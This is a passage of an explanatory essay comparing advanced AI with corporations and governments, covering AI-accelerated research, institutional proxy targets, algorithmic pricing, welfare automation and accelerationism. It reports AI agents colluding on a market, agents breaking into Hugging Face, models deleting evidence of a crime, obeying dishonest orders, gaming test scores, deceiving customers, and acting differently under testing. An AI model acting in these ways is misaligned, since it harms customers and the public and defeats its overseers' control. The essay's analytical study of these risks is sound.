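Even well-matched rivals may settle their differences in ways that harm everyone else, as the North and South did. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents divided up a market among themselves without being told to. The public can benefit from a balance between AI systems only if people have a veto of their own.

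Finally, the powerful must need somebody's cooperation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law works largely by coordinating penalties that ordinary people impose, such as refusing to deal with someone who breaks it. In the table, the ruler holds back because joint resistance leaves him with 0. If he could keep 7 despite joint resistance, he would do better to rob people whatever they did, since restraint earns him at most 6. A breach that gave him permanent power would also remove the later rounds that make it worthwhile for B to help A.

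AI systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and money, so for now people can withdraw their cooperation. That protection weakens as AI takes over people's work, and citizens' protection against the state could weaken too if states no longer need their labour. Anthropic's constitution addresses this by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic trained Claude's conscience and can retrain it, whereas a soldier already has a conscience when he joins the army.

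## How advanced AI differs from firms and states

Companies and governments act through people, who think at human speed, disagree with one another and sometimes refuse orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks this makes corporations a poor guide to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person or group at nearly every cognitive task.

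### What a company can't do

Yudkowsky grants that a company can outperform any individual at work that people can divide up, such as designing an airliner. But many tasks don't divide well. In 2010, Microsoft couldn't have played Go much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, which is why employees can often see a better plan than the one their company is following.

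Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the limit with a simple model. Suppose each person proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the company always picks the best idea, two people will give it an average of about 111, a hundred people 150, and a thousand people 165. (Miles gives lower figures, such as 135 for a thousand people, but the pattern is the same.) The last 900 people add only 15 points. This also requires the company to recognize the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that helped it win the game, but an expert commentator took the move for a mistake, and a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

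Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster, either. Miles compares a company to a disk sent by post, which delivers a lot of information but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* borrows Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superintelligent through speed, through quality of thought, or by combining many lesser minds. Companies come closest to the last, though Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

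Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. They can reorganize departments, but they can't redesign an executive's brain, and Yudkowsky says their attempts at something similar tend to produce more bureaucracy. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own algorithms and run on more hardware.

His remaining points are about what restrains companies. Tobacco companies did terrible things, but their staff would have refused to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. Executives also have personal reasons to hold back. If they had a rival's chief executive murdered, shareholders might profit, but the executives would go to prison. Every company also has to deal with other companies, governments and customers that are about as clever as it is and think just as fast.

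Yudkowsky therefore rejects the argument that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation. He also rejects the claim that corporations are the real danger, unless its proponents first show that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. But most of his points are about ability, so they don't weaken Russell's use of the oil industry to show what happens when an objective leaves things out. If anything, they are reasons to think that a machine with the same flaw would do more damage.

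### Whether the argument proves too much

Katja Grace uses the comparison to question the case for AI risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarizes the standard argument in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people.
3. Such systems will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power.

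Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals people would want. A company that pursued only revenue might do well for years before it had enough influence to harm society openly. Large companies also have far more brainpower and money than any individual. The argument therefore seems to show that corporations will ruin the future. Corporations cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

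Anyone who still accepts the argument for AI has to add to it what makes companies different. Grace suggests that companies may be safe because they consist of people, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She considers an AI catastrophe a reasonable worry but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Even Walmart employs only about one in 4,000 people worldwide, and its employees have their own aims and are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI to keep improving past that point, because people will want it to do things nobody can do now. They also expect competition to increase this demand, because if one party uses AI to win elections, the other will need an AI that can beat it.

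Their reply supplies the missing premise, but the level of ability at which AI could overpower humanity isn't fixed. It rises as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to check others. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. A modern soldier is far deadlier than any of them, but no soldier can take over a modern country alone, because other soldiers have the same weapons. The comparison is reassuring about AI only if AI systems would restrain one another rather than join forces.

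### Governments as the fairer comparison

Another reply to Grace is that she picked the wrong institutions. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and governments have a far worse record. Governments fought two world wars, and nine of them now own about 12,000 nuclear warheads. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Companies may look fairly harmless partly because governments don't let them own such weapons.

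Governments haven't destroyed humanity, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since then, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one.

However, the record doesn't fully support the standard argument about AI. No government has ever ruled the whole world, none has lasted forever, and even the worst left most of humanity alive. The record shows that a powerful organization with bad aims or bad information can kill tens of millions of people, but not whether one could kill everyone. Governments might be unable to do that partly because they, like companies, need people such as Petrov to carry out their plans.

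### Self-improvement at Anthropic and Google

AI companies are the best place to test Yudkowsky's claim that organizations barely improve their own thinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

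*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It is unclear how far the finding extends to work without clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

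If AI did double the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve through better methods as well as through more computing power. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four means getting three from better methods. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, which Cotra assumes are equally important:

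progress on methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling this progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. Yudkowsky makes the same point about companies, although Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on a simple formula and an uncertain starting estimate.

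Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts could be true if AI's help made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, or if it became important only after the report.

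Even a real doubling wouldn't prove that progress will keep accelerating. Grace had warned in 2022 that a feedback loop can be slow, and technology was already helping to improve technology. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, though a shortage could still arise later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

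*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's information technology as part of the organization, which suggests another way to read this evidence. By that definition, Anthropic and its models together are a company improving its own thinking, and Yudkowsky's contrast fits Boeing, his example, better than today's AI companies.

### Speed, copies and rivals

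AI's advantage no longer depends on dividing work into small pieces. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-5 could complete three-hour tasks in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Language models also write faster than people can read. Speed helps less when the work depends on the physical world, since a drug trial that must follow patients for a year can't be finished sooner.

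A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find, hire and train them, whereas an AI developer can run a thousand more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. Each copy starts with everything the original learned in training, but the copies won't necessarily coordinate. In the OpenAI incident, roughly 500 of the 1,200 or so agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so their coordination fell well short of the perfect coordination Yudkowsky imagines among copies of a paperclip maximizer.

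A company that replaces employees with copies of a model may lose people who would have refused an order. The size of this loss depends partly on how developers train the model, since some models reliably refuse certain orders.

For now, the leading AI systems have rivals of similar ability, built by competing companies. Yudkowsky worries that rapid progress would turn a small lead into a decisive one. If everyone moved twice as fast, a developer two months ahead would be four months of ordinary progress ahead, which rivals could probably cope with. At ten times the pace, the lead would be 20 months. It may also be hard to see who is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes its unreleased models.

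### What makes AI easier to control

A developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, as Rivasseau did by leaving out the word "bleeding". Nobody can do this with states, for example by rerunning the Cuban missile crisis to see how often it ends in war.

We learn less from tests about rare failures than about common ones. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. At a 0.3 per cent failure rate, a model handling a million similar requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and better models need harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research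 are getting harder to measure.

Developers can also change a model directly, whereas a board can only pay, persuade or replace a chief executive. But changing a model can have unexpected effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, the resulting model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some recommendations that AI enslave humans.

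Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, which nobody can do with a chief executive's brain. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. But researchers still can't reliably list all of a model's aims, which is much harder than finding one concept.

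These advantages belong mainly to the developer, because outsiders can inspect a model only as far as the company allows. AI therefore shares some of the secrecy of the institutions that build it. METR was better placed than the Bureau of Mines had been with leaded petrol, because it could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It could also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

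People have concluded from the comparison that AI is dangerous, that it is manageable, and that institutions are the real danger. The differences between AI and institutions affect each conclusion differently.

| Feature | Do AI and institutions share it? | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Can pursue a proxy that omits things people value | Shared | Supports "AI is dangerous" |
| Outperforms individuals at work people can divide up | Shared | Supports "AI is manageable", since people already live with such agents |
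| Can far outperform people at work they can't divide up | Not shared: AI already does so at Go | Weakens "AI is manageable" |
| Thinks faster than people | Not shared | Weakens "AI is manageable", because regulators may react too late |
| Rapidly improves its own thinking | Uncertain: METR and Google reached different conclusions about different companies | If true of AI, weakens both "AI is manageable" and "institutions are the real danger" |
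| Can copy itself exactly | Not shared | Weakens "AI is manageable" if the copies work together, which is uncertain |
| Needs people who might refuse | Shared for now, but AI needs fewer of them | Supports "AI is manageable" only while it lasts |
| Has rivals of similar strength | Shared for now | Supports "AI is manageable" unless one developer gets far ahead or the systems collude |
| Could kill people on a huge scale | States have; uncertain for AI | Weakens Grace's objection to "AI is dangerous" |
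| Allows repeated tests, direct retraining and internal inspection | Not shared | Supports "AI is manageable", within the limits of current methods |

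## What happens when institutions use AI to pursue their targets

An AI system can make an institution more harmful by helping it reach a badly chosen target, even if the system isn't superintelligent and has no aims of its own. Danzig expected this use of AI by bureaucracies and markets to be the most immediate concern. Experiments, lawsuits and public inquiries now provide some evidence about it.

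### Four ways AI can help an institution reach its target

Suppose a health insurer pays its managers a bonus for spending less on claims. They can earn it in ways that help customers, such as catching a hospital that bills twice for one scan, or in ways that hurt them, such as rejecting valid claims from people who are too ill to appeal.

AI lets institutions search for savings in finer detail. A manager might try three versions of a rejection letter in a year, while software could try thousands and learn which wording discourages which patients from appealing, even if nobody told it to target the sick. Testing so many options makes it easier to push a proxy to its limit, as the robot does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

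AI also works quickly and on a large scale. A clerk who handles 40 claims a day can wrongly reject at most 40 before the first complaints arrive the next morning, while software could make the same mistake on 100,000 claims overnight.

The insurer would also employ fewer people who might refuse. A clerk may quietly approve a claim or tell a journalist about the bonus. But Köbis and colleagues found that some models follow dishonest orders more often than people do, and Rivasseau found that some delete evidence of a crime.

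The insurer still needs people as staff and as customers who pay premiums from their wages. If AI made it less dependent on them, it would have less reason to treat them well.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this last point to whole societies. It argues that although people control institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, institutions serve people largely because they need people in order to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Coffee growers serve coffee drinkers because the drinkers have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. Likewise, a state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate its people and avoid provoking them.

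If AI did nearly all the work, wages would largely disappear and states could fund themselves by taxing AI companies' profits. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people in general, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Competition would make this hard to stop, because a firm that kept people in charge would lose to one that didn't. Companies that profited from the change could use some of their gains to influence politics, and the resulting laws would help them profit more. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to survive.

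This argument requires AI to replace most human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People can also keep power without working. Pensioners produce little, but governments are careful not to upset them because they vote. However, pensioners live in states that still need their children's labour, so their example is only partly reassuring.

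Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of how governments treat people they don't need economically. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments that rely on oil revenue have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If so, people would do better to strengthen their political rights before they lose their economic importance to AI.

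### An instruction to maximize profit

The other three effects don't depend on such distant predictions. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested whether an ordinary business instruction changes how AI handles safety. Eight language models from different companies played the financial assistant of an invented maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document containing a possible danger and a reassuring comment from the company's own expert:

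- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that this was still below the number that required telling the board.
- Near misses were several times as common on one shift as on the others. The safety manager credited a supervisor who encouraged staff to report them.
- A bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score lay on the boundary between two hazard categories. The company's regulatory expert favoured the milder one.

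In a third of the 3,600 trials, the model received no particular objective. In another third, its instructions said that its main aim was to maximize profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. These instructions raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to refer the matter to the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. In the remaining trials, the profit instructions also spelled out the costs of missing a hazard, and the models recommended referral 66 per cent of the time, still less often than with no particular objective.

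The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning, with or without the instruction. But with the instruction, the share that used a financial argument to dismiss the danger rose from 24 to 36 per cent, and the share that used one in favour of telling the board fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Either argument can be reasonable, because investigations and accidents both cost money.

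The effect varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini each became more than 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk, while Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

Another experiment, with 3,240 trials on four models, compared different objectives and left out the warning against escalating routine matters. Instructions to maximize efficiency and growth each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than an instruction to maximize profit (8.3 points). An equally forceful instruction to prioritize safety had almost no effect (0.6 points). A hospital or ministry that asks its AI for efficiency may therefore have the same problem as a company that asks for profit.

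The documents were deliberately ambiguous, so nobody can say which answers were wrong. A board that receives reports on three-quarters of all borderline cases may be getting too many, and every model reported clear dangers such as a serious fire-safety violation. The profit instruction also led models to rate the same facts as less severe, which is more worrying because a director who reads only the summary can't correct for it. The models are older than the best ones companies use now. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3.

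### Training a model on what sells

A company can also train a model on its results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning versions. In the method that generally worked best, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

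This is a faster version of the selection that favoured dirty paper mills. Nobody deliberately rewarded lying, and the models had instructions to be truthful, but lies that won customers became training data. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

GPT-4o then checked 1,024 messages of each type for deception. The table shows the results for the method that used the audience's comments. "Deceptive" means misrepresenting the product in sales pitches, and spreading disinformation in the other two tasks.

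| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

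El and Zou's abstract makes the effect sound larger. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These are relative increases from low starting points. For example, the 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The first two pairs also combine figures from different models or training methods. And Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

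Simulated audiences are a weak substitute for real ones. El and Zou did ask real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, close to the result with the simulated audience. But the participants chose between descriptions without spending their own money, and a customer who receives a plastic case can return it and leave a bad review. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they replaced the life stories with facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

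### Petrol and rent

Evidence from real markets is older and involves simpler software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster.

Their 2020 working paper found that the software raised profit margins by about 9 per cent on average, but only at stations that had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28 per cent if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

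The speed at which the software matches prices may explain part of this. Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, for a profit of €1,000. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and sells another 5,000 litres, it earns €1,200 a day until the other responds. If its rival's software matches the cut within minutes, it sells 10,000 litres at 8 cents and earns €800. So it has no reason to cut its price, and drivers pay more even though the owners never agreed on anything. The observed rise in margins came only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, possibly because the programs needed time to learn that price cuts would be matched.

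In the American rental market, lawyers alleged something closer to an agreement. Many large landlords gave private data on their rents and vacancies to RealPage, a software company, which used it to recommend rents to landlords who were supposed to be competing. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that coordination through such software cost renters in affected buildings about $70 a month.

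Settlements don't prove that anyone broke the law. Pricing software can also help a landlord follow the market. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using it raised rents faster in booms but also cut them faster in slumps. Other cases continue, including one in Washington, where two landlords agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle claims (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). A judge there has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for RealPage and other landlords (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

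### Welfare debts

Governments have used software in a similar way to recover money from people on benefits. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the income recipients had reported to the welfare agency with the tax office's records. The tax office had yearly totals, but benefits depended on fortnightly income. When recipients didn't supply payslips, the software divided the yearly total by 26.

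Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits during the other half, when she earned nothing. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would then receive a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

Staff had previously investigated such differences themselves, partly by contacting employers. Automation increased cases from about 20,000 a year to up to 20,000 a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, so officials had reason to overlook warnings. These included early legal advice that averaging was unlawful, which the government conceded in court in November 2019. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a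 crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated program to choose which childcare benefit claims its officials should check. The program learned from past cases to give each claim a risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores, and that officials weren't told why the program had picked a case. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

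The program was only part of the cause. The false accusations began years before it existed, and the harsh repayment rule came from officials and judges.

| Case | What the software did | Did it use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Set prices in response to sales and rivals | Probably: a leading supplier used machine learning, but the researchers only inferred which stations had such software |
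| RealPage | Recommended rents using landlords' private data | Partly: a newer product used machine learning, and older ones relied on ordinary statistics |
| Robodebt | Averaged incomes and issued debts | No: it divided by 26 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Chose which claims officials should check | Yes, a simple learning system, but people and fixed rules decided the repayments |

Robodebt shows that an institution doesn't need AI to make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. A capable language model might have done less damage, because it could have read the student's payslips and noticed when she stopped working. But So's results suggest that a model instructed to maximize savings might have given her the benefit of the doubt less often.

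### When prices restrain AI

Markets may also push AI back towards useful work. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score their owners don't value, such as passing a test of their code without solving the real problem. Each agent divides its computing power between useful work and this score. It maximizes:

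m × profit + score

Here m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that affects all of them.

If many agents start chasing the score, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents that care about profit return to doing some useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

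Agents that ignore their assigned tasks may damage other firms, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, so firms share the risk. In the model, a disaster destroys profits but not the agents' scores. When agents expect a disaster, profit matters less to them (m falls), so they pursue their scores more, which makes a disaster more likely.

The same economy can therefore settle in two very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output. Agents may divert about 3 per cent of their computing power, which implies a 14 per cent chance of disaster, or 87 per cent, which makes disaster almost certain. Pinter chose the example's numbers to illustrate the possibility. For more plausible values, he asked four AI models, and their central estimates implied a single outcome, with between 1 and 7 per cent diverted. This is weak evidence, because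 the low diversion was largely built into the models' estimates.

Pinter also finds that extra checking doesn't always help. If every firm checks its agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. In the model, shifting a little of every firm's spending from AI capacity to checking works better.

At best, price discipline aligns an AI agent with its firm's profits. It would stop a pricing program from wasting computing power, but not from helping landlords charge higher rents.

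### Paying for benefit

Edelman and colleagues start from that gap and argue that people need to align institutions along with AI. One of their proposals would change what companies earn money for. Consumers would join large groups, each represented by an AI intermediary that would ask members what they value, measure how much a service helped them, and pay the supplier accordingly. A gym, which can currently profit from members who never come, would earn more when its members stayed fit. A company that makes an AI assistant would earn more when users benefited from it, rather than when they spent longer talking to it.

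A large group could bargain with a big technology company much better than a single user can. AI might also make it affordable to ask thousands of people detailed questions about how a service affected them.

However, measured benefit is still a proxy. A gym paid for healthy members could recruit people who were already fit, and an AI assistant could persuade users that it had improved their lives. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such payments should be small when they would draw effort away from something valuable that nobody can measure. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open problems and call their general approach "still mostly theoretical".

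### Default or design?

Whether AI worsens an institution's misalignment depends partly on which model the institution chooses. Three of the eight models in So's study hardly responded to the profit instruction. Changing the instruction's wording was less reliable than choosing one of these models. An instruction to pursue both profit and safety still raised dismissals by 6.4 points, though this result was borderline statistically significant.

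A company has good reason to avoid the models that failed So's test, because its directors need to hear about dangers. It has less reason to avoid the kind of training El and Zou studied, which may raise sales while the deception harms customers. When El and Zou tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, the service blocked election messages but had no similar restriction on sales or social media.

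AI is therefore likely to amplify misalignment by default where the institution benefits and others are harmed. Pressure to change the design then usually has to come from outside the institution. A settlement with the US Justice Department, proposed in 2025, would let RealPage keep recommending rents but bar its software from using competing landlords' recent private data to do so. Several states are pursuing their own claims and deny that the federal deal settles them (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

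The same software can often serve the public if somebody gives it a different target. A program that compares tax and benefit records could also find people who are receiving less than they are entitled to by law. But a welfare agency that has promised to save the treasury money has little reason to use it this way.

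## The claim that capitalism itself is the dangerous intelligence

People chose the targets behind RealPage's rents and Australia's welfare debts, and could have chosen others. Some writers think changing individual targets won't help much, because capitalism as a whole is already the runaway machine that people fear AI will become. Accelerationists hold this view and mostly think nobody can or should stop the machine. Left-wing critics of the technology industry hold a version of it too, but they want people to take control of the machine, and some suspect that talk of dangerous AI is a way to avoid talking about capitalism.

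### Money that makes more money

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx distinguished two ways of using money. A farmer who sells corn to buy clothes is finished once he has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 has no natural stopping point, because he ends with money he can use to start again. Marx called value that expands in this way an "automatic subject". He described the capitalist as capital personified, a human being who gives capital consciousness and a will.

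Marx had already applied a similar idea to factories in a manuscript of 1858. Mackay and Avanessian explain in *#ACCELERATE#*, a 2014 collection of accelerationist writing, that for Marx a craftsman directs his tool, while a factory worker serves a system of machines and becomes its "conscious organ". Marx expected workers to take over the machines one day, but in the 1970s the French writer Jacques Camatte argued that it was too late because capital had become independent of human will. He argued that people could only walk away from industrial society.

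In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described how markets break up fixed arrangements, such as a custom that keeps land in one family. They called this deterritorialization, and suggested that revolutionaries might push the world market further and "accelerate the process" instead of withdrawing from it. Marx had similarly favoured free trade in 1848 because he thought it would hasten the revolution.

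### Land's feedback argument

The British philosopher Nick Land kept the idea of accelerating capitalism without the hope that it would free the workers. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he has long believed that "capitalism is AI". In his essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources. In "Meltdown", a year later, he imagined markets learning to "manufacture intelligence" while politicians struggled to keep up. Few people understood what he was talking about at the time, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*.

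Land set out the reasoning more fully in "Teleoplexy", his essay in Mackay and Avanessian's collection, and more clearly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). In plain terms, it goes like this:

1. People put off some of their consumption and invest in machines, which let them produce more.
2. The extra output brings in profits, which pay for better machines.
3. This loop speeds up unless something holds it back. Regulation works like the governor on a steam engine, a device that slows the engine when it runs too fast.
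4. People first built machines to serve their own purposes, but the loop rewards anything that increases the power to produce. Producing more therefore becomes the purpose.
5. Prices guide investment by estimating what things will be worth in the future. As they direct more money into automation and computing, the system gets better at improving itself.
6. In the end the machines improve themselves without human help, in an intelligence explosion.

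To illustrate the second and third steps, suppose a mill earns 10 per cent a year on £1,000 worth of machinery. After fifty years, an owner who spends the profits still has £1,000 worth of machinery, while one who reinvests them all at the same rate has about £117,000 worth.

Land concludes that capital "grows in order to grow", with no other purpose, and that humanity is its "temporary host, not its master".

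### Does capital want anything?

A process can grow through feedback without having aims. A forest fire dries out the trees ahead of it, so they ignite more easily and the fire grows faster. But if firefighters clear a strip of land in its path, the fire can't plan a way around it.

Capital seems better at getting around obstacles. When a government taxes one kind of investment, money soon moves into another. But companies and funds do the planning, and they can pass List's test for being agents, while the market as a whole fails it.

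Land could reply that no single brain cell has a person's aims either. But if capital were one agent that sought its own growth, it should avoid destroying itself. Before 2008, many banks profited from risky loans that together helped cause a crash, which wiped out trillions of dollars. An agent trying to increase total wealth would have had good reason to stop them. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's philosophy, raises a related problem by contrasting his vision of a technological singularity with the climate crisis. It finds that he describes real tendencies in capitalism, but that contradictions in his work give reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human beings.

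Land sometimes claims less than his slogans suggest. In "Teleoplexy" he says that the purposes he has in mind are indistinguishable from teleonomy, the appearance of purpose that natural selection produces. A heart looks designed to pump blood, though nobody designed it. Similarly, competition among the paper mills that dumped their waste produced a dirty river without anyone planning it. This weaker claim is plausible, and such a process can do great harm. But the claim doesn't support talk of an invasion or an escape, which would require something that plans.

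The claim that capital grows only in order to grow is also wrong about the present economy. Consumers still buy most of what the American economy produces, so most of it ends up with people who wanted it. In an economy organized only for growth, workers would get just enough to keep them working, and everything else would go into machines.

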